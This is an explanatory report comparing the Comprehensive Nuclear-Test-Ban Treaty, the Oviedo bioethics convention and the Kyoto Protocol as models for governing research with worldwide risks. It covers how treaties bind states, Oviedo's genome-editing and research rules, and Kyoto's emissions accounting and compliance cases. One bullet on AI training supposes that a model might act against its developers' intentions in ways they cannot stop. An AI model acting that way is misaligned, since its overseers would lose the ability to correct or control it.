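# Treaty models for governing science with worldwide dangers: bioethics conventions, climate agreements and test-ban treaties compared

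## The three treaties and the problem of dangerous research

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Between September 1996 and December 1997, governments completed three that deal with science or technology whose effects cross borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion. The Oviedo Convention, a European agreement on bioethics, bans certain methods in medicine and research, including heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that descendants would inherit. The Kyoto Protocol capped the greenhouse gases that industrialised countries could emit. The three treaties have quite different methods and records, which makes them useful models for a newer problem, research that could cause harm worldwide.

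### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Diplomats first agree on the wording, a step called adoption, which binds nobody. Governments then sign, and for most large treaties a signature commits them to rather little. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it gains the right to ratify. By ratifying, a signatory formally accepts the treaty's obligations. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty will require. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

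A government can sign a treaty and then fail to win approval for it at home. President Clinton signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996, but the United States Senate's 1999 vote on it fell well short of the necessary two-thirds majority, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States has therefore been a signatory for thirty years without ratifying the treaty.

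A ratified treaty becomes binding law only when it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own conditions for that. The Oviedo Convention needed five ratifications. The CTBT needs ratification by all 44 states listed in its annex, and it is still not in force, although Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026 (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, 2026).

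A party is a state that has ratified or acceded to a treaty. Once in force, the treaty binds its parties but not other states. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets general rules for treaties, parties must perform a treaty in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to justify breaking it. Strictly, the Vienna Convention uses "contracting State" for one that has consented to a treaty not yet in force, so the CTBT, which is not in force, has no parties, but most writing ignores the distinction.

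These rules bind governments, but most scientists work for universities, hospitals and companies, so a treaty applies to their laboratories only through national law. The Oviedo Convention requires each party to put the convention's provisions into national legislation, and the CTBT requires each party to refrain from nuclear explosions and prevent them anywhere under its control.

Governments often prefer commitments that are less binding than a treaty. The United Nations notes that they tend to choose the word "declaration" deliberately, to show that they are stating aspirations and taking on no duties, as they did at Rio in 1992. But the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gained legal force over time as custom. A voluntary pledge is even less binding, since the government that makes it can drop it. The first Trump administration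 declined to send the CTBT back to the Senate but pledged not to resume testing unless the safety and effectiveness of the American arsenal required it. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered testing to start. The energy secretary quickly denied any such plan and no test had followed by September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations reports, but the pledge itself would not have prevented one.

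### The three treaties

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention, opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, on 4 April 1997 and entered into force on 1 December 1999. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of European states, separate from the European Union. The convention forbids the creation of human embryos for research and any intervention that aims to change the genome of descendants. It permits research on people only under conditions such as consent and independent review. Most of these rules protect individual patients, but the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on human rights and biomedicine* (1997) also warns that misuse of genetics may endanger "not only the individual but the species itself". It describes the ultimate fear as the deliberate production of people, or whole groups,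 with chosen characteristics.

The Kyoto Protocol added binding emissions targets to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), under which industrialised countries were asked only to adopt policies and report on them. Governments adopted the protocol on 11 December 1997, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005, according to the UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol*. Its targets covered 37 industrialised countries and the European Union, and together amounted to an average cut of 5 per cent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. These countries received targets because they were largely responsible for the greenhouse gases already in the air. The protocol does not restrict research, but it belongs in the comparison because governments used it to try to limit an activity that none of them was ready to abolish.

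Countries negotiated the CTBT in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus. The talks ended in August 1996 without unanimity, so the United Nations General Assembly took the unusual step of adopting the treaty by a vote on 10 September, as described in *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, the physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. Protests over the health effects of testing had already produced a partial ban in 1963, which covered the atmosphere, space and the sea, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground and developing new weapons. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (1996) bans underground tests too, mainly because, according to its preamble, ending nuclear explosions constrains the improvement of nuclear weapons and the development of advanced new types. The fear of an arms race persists. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi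 Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption of testing would risk "triggering reciprocal tests", as reported by Lederer (2026) in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

A test explosion is an experiment. The CTBT does not require states to give up existing bombs, but it bans the explosions designers would use to find out whether a new one works. In that sense it is a treaty about research, arguably more so than its place in the history of arms control suggests.

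### What counts as high-risk research

High-risk research is research in which an accident, misuse or success could cause harm across the world. Four examples give an idea of the range:

- Enhanced pathogens. In 2011 scientists engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread easily among ferrets. Supporters argued that the work would help to prepare a remedy in case the virus mutated that way in nature, and sceptics feared an escape or an imitator, according to Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*.
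- Mirror-image bacteria. These would be cells built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in ordinary life. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by molecular shape, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against them.
- Climate-intervention experiments. Researchers could test ways to cool the planet, for instance by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. A small release does very little. A large programme might cool the planet exactly as intended and still shift rainfall in countries that had no say in it.
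- Training of advanced AI. Developers run enormous computations over data to produce a model, and they learn much of what it can do only afterwards. The model might help an attacker, or act against its developers' intentions in ways that they cannot stop.

The threshold for a global catastrophe is a matter of convention. Wilson repeats a rule of thumb that an event killing 10 million people would qualify and one killing 10,000 would not. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. Treaty design depends mainly on the harm spreading beyond the state that allowed the work, and not much on which threshold is used.

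In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) point out that bioengineering, AI and geoengineering can go ahead anywhere in the world. A national ban may therefore only move the work to another country. Wilson reports that in the early 2010s a customer could already order a custom genome online for a few thousand dollars and find DNA synthesis machines on eBay. For AI, Rhodes and Kemp cite a 2017 survey of 45 projects in 30 countries that aimed to build machines with roughly human-level intelligence.

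Each government also has a reason to let others restrict risky research first. A country that restricts it gives up discoveries, and perhaps industrial or military advantage, while most of the added safety goes to other countries. A treaty can change this incentive because each state gives up the activity in return for the same promise from the rest, but it achieves little if the states that matter stay out or cheat.

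In their survey, first published in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp found no international law dealing directly with the development of human-level AI, and large gaps in the law on solar geoengineering. Wilson had already proposed a single treaty for all emerging technologies. One obstacle is a lack of political appetite for new treaties. Wilson and Baum describe "treaty fatigue", in which poorer countries lack the resources to administer more agreements and some richer ones are unwilling to pay for them. The other obstacle is that activities that look alike in a list of dangers can differ greatly in what a treaty can do about them.

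### Four questions that decide the design

Much of that difference depends on whether a rule can define the forbidden act, whether outsiders can see it, whether harm comes from a single act or builds up over many, and how many actors could commit it.

| | Oviedo Convention | Kyoto Protocol | CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rule define the forbidden act? | Mostly, but by its aim | Yes, as a quantity | Yes, as a physical event |
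| Can outsiders see it? | Hardly | Partly, through national records | Yes, except perhaps very small explosions |
| One act or accumulation? | One act for the person, many for the species | Accumulation | One act |
| How many can do it? | Many clinics and laboratories | Everyone | A few states |

The CTBT's ban is the easiest of the three to define. It covers nuclear explosions for both military and civilian purposes, according to CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*, so a state cannot evade it by calling an explosion civil engineering. Its wording follows that of the 1963 partial ban, according to the article-by-article analysis *ARTICLE I*. The text does not specify in technical terms where a nuclear explosion begins, which leaves some room for argument about very small ones, but applying the ban does not require judging the tester's intent. Regulators do have to judge intent under the Oviedo Convention.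 Radiotherapy for cancer may alter a patient's eggs or sperm, but the Council of Europe places it outside the convention's ban because the alteration is a side effect. Kyoto avoided the problem by capping total emissions rather than forbidding any particular act. High-risk research adds another difficulty, because the dangerous property, such as a virus's ability to spread, may become known only after the experiment is over.

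The three activities differ more in how easily they can be detected from outside. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the earth, and instruments on other continents can record it. Editing an embryo in a dish sends out no signal. The Oviedo Convention helps only modestly. A party must explain how its law implements the convention if the Council of Europe's Secretary General asks, but that explanation is not reliable evidence of what laboratories do. Greenhouse gas emissions fall between the two. Governments calculate their national emissions, largely from records of fuel use and industrial activity, and submit annual inventories for review under the UNFCCC. When an activity cannot be detected from outside, a treaty must rely on either national regulators or inspectors, and states with commercial or military secrets tend to resist inspections.

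Enforcement can come later when harm builds up gradually than when a single act can do serious damage. No single tonne of carbon dioxide does measurable damage, so Kyoto could give countries five years to balance their accounts and deal with any excess afterwards. One nuclear test, however, may teach a designer what he needs to know and prompt a rival to test. With heritable genome editing, a single procedure can do lasting harm to the child born from it, but the human gene pool would change noticeably only after a great many such births. An escaped pathogen is the hardest case. A penalty after the outbreak may deter other laboratories but does not stop the virus, so the rules have to be enforced before the experiment starts.

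The number of capable actors matters because each one must be persuaded and monitored. The CTBT's drafters could list the 44 states whose ratification it needs. All of them had nuclear power or research reactors, as the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's page *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. Everyone emits greenhouse gases, but Kyoto simplified the problem by holding governments responsible for national totals and setting targets for only some of them. The Oviedo Convention could not simplify its task in this way, and it relies on each party's courts and penalties to reach clinics and laboratories. The number of actors can also grow. Wilson notes that even high-school students have entered an international competition in synthetic biology since 2003. A treaty written for a handful of government facilities could need to cover thousands of small ones within a couple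 of decades.

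## How the Oviedo Convention bans and conditions research methods

Article 15 of the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention (1997) allows biomedical research unless a rule restricts it. Some restrictions are bans that apply even if the patient consents and an ethics committee approves. Others are conditions, and researchers who meet them may proceed.

The drafters kept the convention short because they wanted it to hold only the main principles, and the details went into additional protocols, which are separate treaties. A state can join a protocol only if it also joins the convention, but it can join the convention without joining any protocol. The Council of Europe lists four protocols, on cloning, transplants, biomedical research and genetic testing.

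### The flat bans

Article 13 puts two limits on changes to the human genome. First, any deliberate change must have a preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. A genetic change meant to make a healthy athlete stronger is therefore unlawful, even if it could not be inherited. Second, an intervention is lawful only if "its aim is not to introduce any modification in the genome" of descendants. This limit has no medical exception, so it applies even to a doctor who wants to remove a lethal disease from a family line.

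Article 18 forbids the creation of human embryos for research. Each country decides for itself whether scientists may experiment on embryos that already exist, such as those left over from fertility treatment. A country that allows such research must give the embryo "adequate protection", which the convention does not define.

The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), a reaction to the cloning of mammals, forbids any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. "Genetically identical" means having the same genes in the nucleus, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998). In nuclear transfer, one of the main cloning methods, a scientist puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. The egg still has a few genes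 in its mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, so the clone would not match the original exactly. If the definition included those genes, a clinic could have argued that the ban did not apply. The protocol leaves scientists free to clone cells and tissues for medicine.

Each party's national law defines "human being", so parties may disagree about whether the cloning protocol covers a cloned embryo that is never implanted. The Council of Europe planned a separate protocol on embryos, but it is not among the convention's four protocols.

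Article 26 lets parties make exceptions by law to much of the convention where a democratic society needs them for public safety, crime prevention, public health or the rights of others. Parties cannot make such exceptions to Article 13 or the cloning protocol. Article 18 has no such protection, so in theory a party could make an exception to the embryo ban on one of those grounds. The drafters took the grounds partly from the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's main human-rights treaty, but deliberately left out national security and the economy, according to the Council of Europe's 1997 explanatory report. They also ruled out war as a ground. These limits are strict for a treaty, although a state can still enter a reservation when it joins, which exempts it from a provision that conflicts with its existing law.

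### What the word "aim" does

The word "aim" keeps side effects, such as those of radiotherapy, outside Article 13. It also allows for much laboratory research. A scientist who edits sperm to study how a disease gene works, and then discards them, is not trying to change any descendant. The 1997 explanatory report accepts such work on eggs and sperm if it stays in the laboratory and an ethics or regulatory body has approved it.

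The drawback is that the same edit, made with the same equipment, can be lawful or unlawful depending on what the scientist plans to do next. A regulator could not tell the difference by examining the cells. It becomes visible later, when a clinic uses the edited cells to start a pregnancy.

By 2020 it was somewhat unclear whether Article 13 allowed basic research. The explanatory report mentioned eggs and sperm but not embryos. The article also allows only preventive, diagnostic and therapeutic purposes, which a reader could take to exclude experiments done only to learn something. The committee in charge of the convention reviewed the article from November 2020, decided not to change it, and agreed on clarifications, which appear in the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022).

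The clarifications confirm that Article 13 applies to research as well as treatment. Scientists may modify the genome to gain knowledge relevant to preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. As with eggs and sperm, they need approval to work on embryos and on the cells that develop into eggs and sperm. Nobody may use any of this material for procreation after an intervention that Article 13 forbids. The delegations supported the text at the committee's June 2022 meeting, although one said it would abstain (Council of Europe, 2022). The clarifications now form an addendum to the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, so they guide national regulators without binding them.

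The rules sort some typical projects as follows.

| Project | Lawful? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a patient's blood cells to treat a disease | Yes, under conditions | Medical purpose, no heritable aim |
| Editing a healthy athlete's muscle cells for strength | No | No medical purpose (Article 13) |
| Giving chemotherapy that damages a patient's sperm | Yes | The damage is a side effect |
| Editing a leftover embryo in a dish to study a disease | Yes, if national law allows embryo research and a review body approves | No plan for a birth |
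| Creating an embryo for the same study | No | Article 18 |
| Editing an embryo's DNA and starting a pregnancy with it | No | Heritable aim (Article 13) |
| Cloning a person | No, in countries that have joined the 1998 protocol | Same nuclear genes |

At least one technique is hard to classify under Article 13. Some researchers are exploring "one-generation" edits, which would affect the person who grows from an embryo but not that person's children. *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (Schennach, 2023), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, places these edits outside Article 13. That reading works if "descendants" means the descendants of the edited embryo. It is harder to defend for an edited egg or sperm, because the resulting child is already a descendant of the person who supplied it.

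### One study under the conditions

Most research on people uses none of the banned methods but must meet the convention's conditions. Article 16 states these briefly, and the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2005) turns them into a procedure for the countries that have joined the protocol.

A doctor might want to test a gene therapy on twenty adults with an inherited blood disease, in two countries that have joined the protocol. She would take blood-forming cells from each patient, edit them, clear the patient's bone marrow with chemotherapy and put the edited cells back. Article 13 does not prohibit this, because the purpose is therapeutic and she does not aim to change the genome of any descendant. But she may not treat anyone until the project has been through independent review.

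She needs an ethics committee's examination in each of the two countries. The protocol lists twenty items of information that a committee should receive where they are relevant, including:

- her qualifications and funding
- the methods and the foreseeable risks
- how she will choose and recruit patients
- any payments, conflicts of interest and commercial plans
- insurance, if there is any
- a summary in plain language
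- every other committee that has received the project, and what it decided

The last item helps a committee notice "forum shopping", in which researchers look for somewhere that will accept a project considered unethical elsewhere, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights* (2005).

The reviewers must consider whether the researcher needs human subjects at all. If animal tests or computer models would give comparable results, the study cannot go ahead. The reviewers also check whether the study is scientifically sound. Twenty patients, for example, may be too few to show whether the therapy works. The study would then expose them to risk without producing a useful result, which the Council of Europe regards as unethical by definition. The study should also include no more patients than it needs to reach a valid result.

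Then the reviewers weigh the risks against the benefits. Patients with a severe disease who might recover can reasonably take a larger risk than patients with a mild infection. If the doctor also wanted healthy volunteers, who would gain nothing medically, the risk to them would have to be "acceptable" however valuable the results. The rule is stricter for people who cannot consent, such as young children. A study that offers them no direct benefit may involve only minimal risk and burden, such as a single blood sample.

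The committee's membership must reflect both lay and professional views. An accountant or an engineer can count as a lay member, since the aim is to include people from outside medicine and biomedical research. Members with a conflict of interest must declare it and take no part in the review. The committee gives a reasoned opinion, but in many countries that opinion is only advice to a ministry or medicines regulator, which makes the decision. The protocol does not require the opinion to be favourable, so a regulator could approve the study against the committee's advice and still satisfy the duty of ethics review.

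After approval, the doctor can ask patients to take part. She must tell them the purpose, the risks, who is paying for the study and what the ethics committee concluded. Their consent must be explicit and documented, and they can withdraw at any time without losing medical care. Some may find it hard to refuse their own doctor, so the Council of Europe recommends that a neutral person ask for their consent. The doctor may pay patients for their time and expenses, but not to accept more risk.

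The duties continue once treatment begins. If another team reports leukaemia in patients who received a similar therapy, the country must make sure that someone re-examines the project and decides whether it should stop or change, and whether the patients need to be told and consent again. When the study ends, the doctor reports to the committee or regulator and takes steps to publish the results.

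She cannot avoid these requirements by moving the trial to a country outside the protocol. Sponsors and researchers within a party's jurisdiction must follow the protocol's principles wherever they run or direct a study, and the party must take measures to ensure this where necessary. This rule partly addresses the worry that strict rules merely move research abroad, but it doesn't cover researchers who were never within a party's jurisdiction.

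The review has a larger gap for dangerous research because the protocol has no test for risks to people outside the study. The committee's purpose is to protect participants, and it weighs a project's benefits to science and society only against the risks to participants. It may raise a danger to outsiders under the file's general heading of other ethical issues. The protocol does not apply at all to experiments without human participants, such as making a flu virus more transmissible among ferrets.

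### From the treaty to the laboratory

The convention's rules apply to researchers through national law, though not always through a new statute. Where a country's constitution permits, its courts can apply the clearer articles directly, particularly those that give rights to individuals. Vaguer articles usually need legislation.

Article 23 requires each party to have courts that can stop or prevent a violation at short notice. For example, if a prosecutor learned that a clinic was about to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a judge should be able to forbid it in time. The drafters insisted on speed because some of the harm would be irreversible. Article 23 is the most useful enforcement article for dangers that must be prevented, but only if a prosecutor learns of them beforehand.

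Article 24 entitles a person who suffers "undue" damage to fair compensation. The word "undue" excludes damage that is part of the treatment, as in an amputation. National law determines how a victim claims and whether the victim must prove fault. Article 25 requires parties to provide "appropriate sanctions", in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and its possible consequences. The convention sets no minimum, so one country could imprison a researcher for an act that another punishes with a fine.

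International supervision is weak. The convention has no inspectors and no regular reporting. Under Article 30, the Secretary General can ask a state to explain its national law, which may reveal a missing statute but is unlikely to reveal a secret experiment. Patients cannot sue under the convention at the European Court of Human Rights. They can complain there only if the same facts also violate the European Convention on Human Rights. In March 2026 the Council of Europe announced a strategic plan to 2030 that includes strengthening the convention's implementation.

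Governments had stronger options than the one they adopted. In 1995 the Parliamentary Assembly proposed a monitoring body connected with the European Court of Human Rights, and an early draft of the convention would have let national courts send questions to the court during a case. The judges objected that an answer might constrain them if the same dispute later reached them as a human-rights complaint. They suggested advisory opinions unconnected to any particular case, and the drafters agreed. Under Article 29, a party's government or a two-thirds majority of the parties' representatives on the bioethics committee can ask the court what the convention means.

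Nobody requested an advisory opinion for twenty years. The committee sent the first request in December 2019, and the European Court of Human Rights turned it down in *Request for an advisory opinion under Article 29* (2021). The committee had asked about Article 7, which covers treating people with serious mental disorders without their consent, and wanted to know the minimum safeguards a country's law must contain. Five governments, including Russia and Turkey, argued that the court had no jurisdiction over the Oviedo Convention. The court disagreed but declined to answer. In its view, the drafters had deliberately left the safeguards to each country, so adding a list would be making policy. Answering would also have required it to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, on which it might later have to rule in a real case. Four of the seventeen judges dissented.

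In the law article *The ECtHR's Decision to Dismiss the First Request*, Asta (2022) expects the refusal to put the court's advisory role "back in the attic". That may be too pessimistic for research. The court contrasted Article 7 with more detailed provisions such as Articles 16 and 17, and a question about the meaning of "aim" in Article 13 looks much more like ordinary interpretation. A request on that question could still fail if a similar issue might come up in a human-rights case. Scientists who want the ban relaxed are unlikely to get much help from the court anyway. The judges found no basis for reading the Oviedo Convention as they read the European Convention on Human Rights, which they treat as a "living instrument" whose meaning can develop with present-day conditions.

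### The argument over the ban

Article 13's ban on heritable editing has no safety test and no expiry date, so its defenders need reasons that would still hold if editing were perfectly safe. If safety were the only objection, a moratorium would be enough, and governments could lift it once the technique was safe enough.

Schennach, an Austrian member of the Parliamentary Assembly, offers several arguments for keeping the ban. Future generations cannot consent to a change they will inherit and cannot undo. Therapy is also hard to separate from enhancement, since a doctor restoring someone's lung capacity has to decide whether to aim for the average or the optimum, and an army might want soldiers who need less sleep. Enhancement would offend human dignity by implying that an unmodified person is worth less, and the rich would probably get it first. Schennach also borrows an argument from the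 cloning protocol, that a random mix of genes protects people from having their genetic make-up chosen by someone else. He wants the ban to stay even if the technology becomes safe, and the Assembly's social affairs committee unanimously adopted his draft recommendation to keep it in September 2023.

The argument from consent is weaker for the child whose genes are edited than for later generations. Nobody consents to the genes they are born with, and the convention itself lets parents authorise treatment for a child too young to decide, but parents do not usually make medical decisions for their great-grandchildren. The argument from randomness has difficulties too. Correcting one disease gene leaves nearly all the rest to chance. The convention also lets parents interfere with chance already, since it does not limit the testing of embryos for serious hereditary disease and allows parents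 to choose a child's sex to avoid a serious sex-linked disorder. Defenders of the ban can answer that choosing an embryo means accepting a combination that nature produced, whereas editing creates a new one. Much of the disagreement is about how much that difference matters morally.

Article 13 already requires regulators to separate treatment from enhancement when doctors edit the cells of living patients. The 2022 clarifications refer them to accepted medical standards such as the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. If regulators can draw this line for adults, it is not obvious why they could not draw it for embryos. Schennach answers that commercial, military or scientific interests could influence what counts as a severe disease. That danger is real, but it also exists for adult patients.

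Many scientists would prefer a regulated route to clinical use. In 2018 the organisers of an international summit on genome editing called for a "translational pathway", a series of standards that a technique must meet on its way from the laboratory to patients. At the same summit, a Chinese researcher described having already edited embryos that became children. In 2020 a commission of the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society proposed limiting any first uses to severe single-gene diseases, and to couples with no other way, or only very poor ways, of having a healthy child genetically related to them both. Each country would decide whether to allow such uses. The European societies for human genetics and for human reproduction also favour regulation if scientists can overcome the safety problems. None of these bodies considered the technique ready, and the organisers of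 the 2023 summit found that the conditions for using it were still unmet.

The medical case for editing rests on a small group of couples. Clinics can usually test several embryos and choose one without the disease, but not when every embryo will inherit it, as can happen if one parent has two copies of a dominant disease gene. For these couples, editing might be the only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both of them. Some supporters also appeal to the right to life and the right to benefit from scientific progress.

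Schennach replies that these couples are extremely rare and have alternatives, including adoption, donated eggs or sperm, and perhaps treatment of the child after birth. He argues that human-rights law recognises no right to a child, still less to a genetically related one. Parents would also still have to choose among embryos, because editing never works every time and the clinic would have to test the results. He also objects that experts have moved from asking whether editing is safe to asking which risks are acceptable, while the public has hardly discussed whether to do it at all. Article 28 of the convention obliges parties to ensure that this discussion takes place. Biopolitical Times' *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* (2022), from a campaign group, goes further, calling the proposed pathway an effort to "blow past" widespread agreement against heritable editing.

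The scientists can answer some of this. A condition's rarity is a poor reason to refuse treatment, and the commission's criteria were narrow because few couples would qualify. The scientists have more trouble answering Schennach's warning that some side effects might appear only after several generations. Unlike an ordinary trial, a trial of heritable editing would also have to follow the participants' children and grandchildren, who never agreed to join and could refuse to take part under the convention's rules on research.

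## How the Kyoto Protocol capped emissions and penalised the excess

Kyoto's national caps worked as allowances. To stay within its allowance, a government could cut emissions at home or pay for cuts elsewhere.

### From a base year to an allowance

Each country's allowance depended on its emissions in a base year, which was 1990 for most countries. A few formerly communist countries got larger allowances by choosing a year in the late 1980s, before their heavy industry collapsed. Each government converted its base-year emissions of six gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, then added them up. An annex to the protocol set the country's target as a percentage of that total. Japan and Canada had to average 6 per cent below their base-year emissions, Russia could stay at its base-year level, and Iceland could go 10 per cent above.

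A country with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a target of 6 per cent below that level could emit an average of 94 million tonnes a year, or 470 million tonnes over five years, which was its assigned amount. The limit applied only to the five-year total, so the country could exceed 94 million tonnes in a cold year and make up for it later.

Each country with a target held its assigned amount as electronic units, one per tonne, in a national registry that worked much like a bank account. It could add units by buying them from another country with a target, paying for projects that reduced emissions abroad, or planting forests to absorb carbon. At the end of the commitment period, it had to "retire" one unit for every tonne it had emitted by moving that unit permanently into a separate account.

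Some countries had far more units than they needed. Ukraine emitted about 2 billion tonnes over the five years and still held about 4 billion units in November 2015, according to Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol*. Much of its surplus came from the collapse of Soviet industry after 1990 and had little to do with climate policy.

### How reviewers checked the figures

Gillenwater, who led the development of the reviewers' training courses, describes in *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* (2010) how governments' annual inventories were reviewed. The protocol's secretariat checked that each inventory was complete, and then a team of trained experts nominated by governments examined the estimates. The team for Ukraine's first review included specialists from Mongolia on agriculture, Russia on land use and Moldova on waste. The Ukrainian government could comment on a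 draft before the UNFCCC issued the report.

If an estimate was too poor, the reviewers could recommend a "conservative adjustment", a replacement figure that erred on the side of higher emissions. A careless government could in effect lose part of its allowance, so it had a reason to keep good records. Governments could contest an adjustment, as a note by the UNFCCC explains Kazakhstan did over its emissions from coking coal, but the protocol's Compliance Committee applied an adjustment in that case anyway.

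The reviewers depended on data that governments supplied. They could spot gaps, arithmetic errors and figures that clashed with other statistics, but consistently falsified records would have been much harder to detect. There were also too few reviewers. In the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008), the committee warned that this shortage could seriously compromise the reviews. Canada's initial review had taken almost thirteen months, against a limit of twelve, and Luxembourg was nearly three years late with one of its reports.

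### A hundred days to buy the missing units

Suppose the country with 470 million units had emitted 500 million tonnes. It would have been 30 million units short but not yet in breach of the protocol, because every country had another hundred days to buy units after experts finished reviewing emissions for the final year of the period. For the first period, the deadline was 18 November 2015, according to the UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2016) in a case about Ukraine. At €5 a unit, for example, the missing 30 million would have cost €150 million, and the country would have complied in full.

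This made compliance cheap as long as other countries had spare units. Ukraine's surplus alone could have covered the shortfall more than sixty times. It also made the system slow, since the accounts for 2008 to 2012 stayed open for almost three years after the period ended.

### The Compliance Committee

A country that was still short after the hundred days had to answer to the Compliance Committee. Under the UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the committee had twenty members, ten in a facilitative branch that advised governments and ten in an enforcement branch that ruled on breaches. The parties elected the members, who served as individuals rather than government representatives. Members of the enforcement branch needed legal experience.

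Each branch had one member from each of the five United Nations regions, one from a small island state, two from industrialised countries and two from other countries. If the members could not reach consensus, a decision needed three quarters of the votes. In the enforcement branch, it also needed a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the other members. Industrialised countries could expect about four of the ten seats, so two of their members could block a ruling that the other eight supported. Only industrialised countries had targets, and the double majority assured them that members from other countries could not rule against them alone.

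An expert review team could open a case, and a government could report itself or, with supporting evidence, another government. The enforcement branch had three weeks to decide whether the complaint had substance. The accused government then had ten weeks to reply and could ask for a hearing, normally in public. If the branch made a preliminary finding against it, the government had another ten weeks to respond, and the branch had to reach its final decision within four weeks of the response. The whole procedure was supposed to take about 35 weeks, according to the UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*. Cases about access to trading followed a faster timetable.

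A government could appeal only against a ruling on its emissions target, and only if it believed the branch had denied it due process. It could not appeal on the ground that the branch had misjudged the facts. It had 45 days to appeal, and the ruling stood in the meantime. The parties could override the ruling by a three-quarters vote, but the case then went back to the same branch.

The enforcement branch could not choose freely among penalties, because the rules tied each one to a type of failure.

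| Failure | Consequences |
|---|---|
| Inadequate inventories, reports or accounts | A public declaration, and a plan within three months to fix the problem |
| Failure to meet the conditions for trading | Suspension from all the trading schemes until the country met them |
| Emissions above the units held | A public declaration, a deduction of 1.3 times the excess from the next allowance, a plan to meet the next target, and a ban on selling units |

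The country with the 30 million tonne excess would lose 39 million tonnes from its next allowance. If its target stayed the same, it would have 431 million tonnes for the following five years instead of 470 million. The deduction works like a five-year loan of 30 million tonnes at an interest rate of a little over 5 per cent a year. The country also could not sell units, although it could still buy them.

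The facilitative branch could offer advice, help arrange money or technology, and make recommendations. It was also supposed to warn countries that looked likely to miss their targets, but it seems to have done little. The UNFCCC's *Questions of Implementation* lists twelve cases for the enforcement branch and one for the facilitative branch. According to IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, the facilitative branch discussed review reports on Canada and Italy at one meeting and agreed to continue considering them.

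### The cases

The first enforcement case concerned how Greece managed its national emissions inventory. In 2007 the Greek environment ministry took over the inventory from a contractor, and by early 2008 it had passed part of the technical work to another contractor. The reviewers had been unable to meet the new staff and could not tell whether the old team had passed on its knowledge. One inventory had also arrived seven months late.

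In April 2008 the branch ruled against Greece by eight votes to one and barred it from trading. Greece had submitted its next inventory on time, but the branch did not accept this as proof that the system would survive another change of staff. It wanted reviewers to visit the country and examine an inventory that the new team had produced. In October it found Greece's plan to fix the system inadequate and asked for another. Greece regained access to trading on 13 November, after almost seven months, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

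Canada's case, also in 2008, concerned its registry, which was not in order when the reviewers published their report in April. Canada had a registry in place by its hearing on 14 June, and the branch dropped the case the next day. The different outcomes make some sense, because it takes longer to judge a new team's competence than to check whether a registry connects to the central system.

Most of the later cases resembled these two. The legal scholar Alexander Zahar describes the majority as problems of institutional design that governments soon fixed. Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania, like Greece, had faults in their national inventory systems. Slovakia disputed an adjustment to its inventory, and Monaco submitted its reports late. Croatia's case bore more directly on the emissions limits, because its government had added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, which would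 have raised its allowance.

Suspension from trading usually lasted months. Ukraine regained access in March 2012, five months after the ruling against it, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Romania waited ten and a half months, until July 2012, according to the database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol*. Neither country lost any units. The protocol's penalties did not include fines or confiscation of credits, according to the UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol compliance procedure with respect to Liechtenstein*, so suspension mainly delayed a country's trades. The delay mattered little to a country that only needed to buy units, because the final deadline was years away. A seller could lose more if the price fell while it waited. Prices for units from Kyoto projects fell steeply in 2011 and 2012, when Romania and Ukraine were both suspended for a time.

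Only two cases reached the question of whether a country had met its emissions target. Neither country was short of units.

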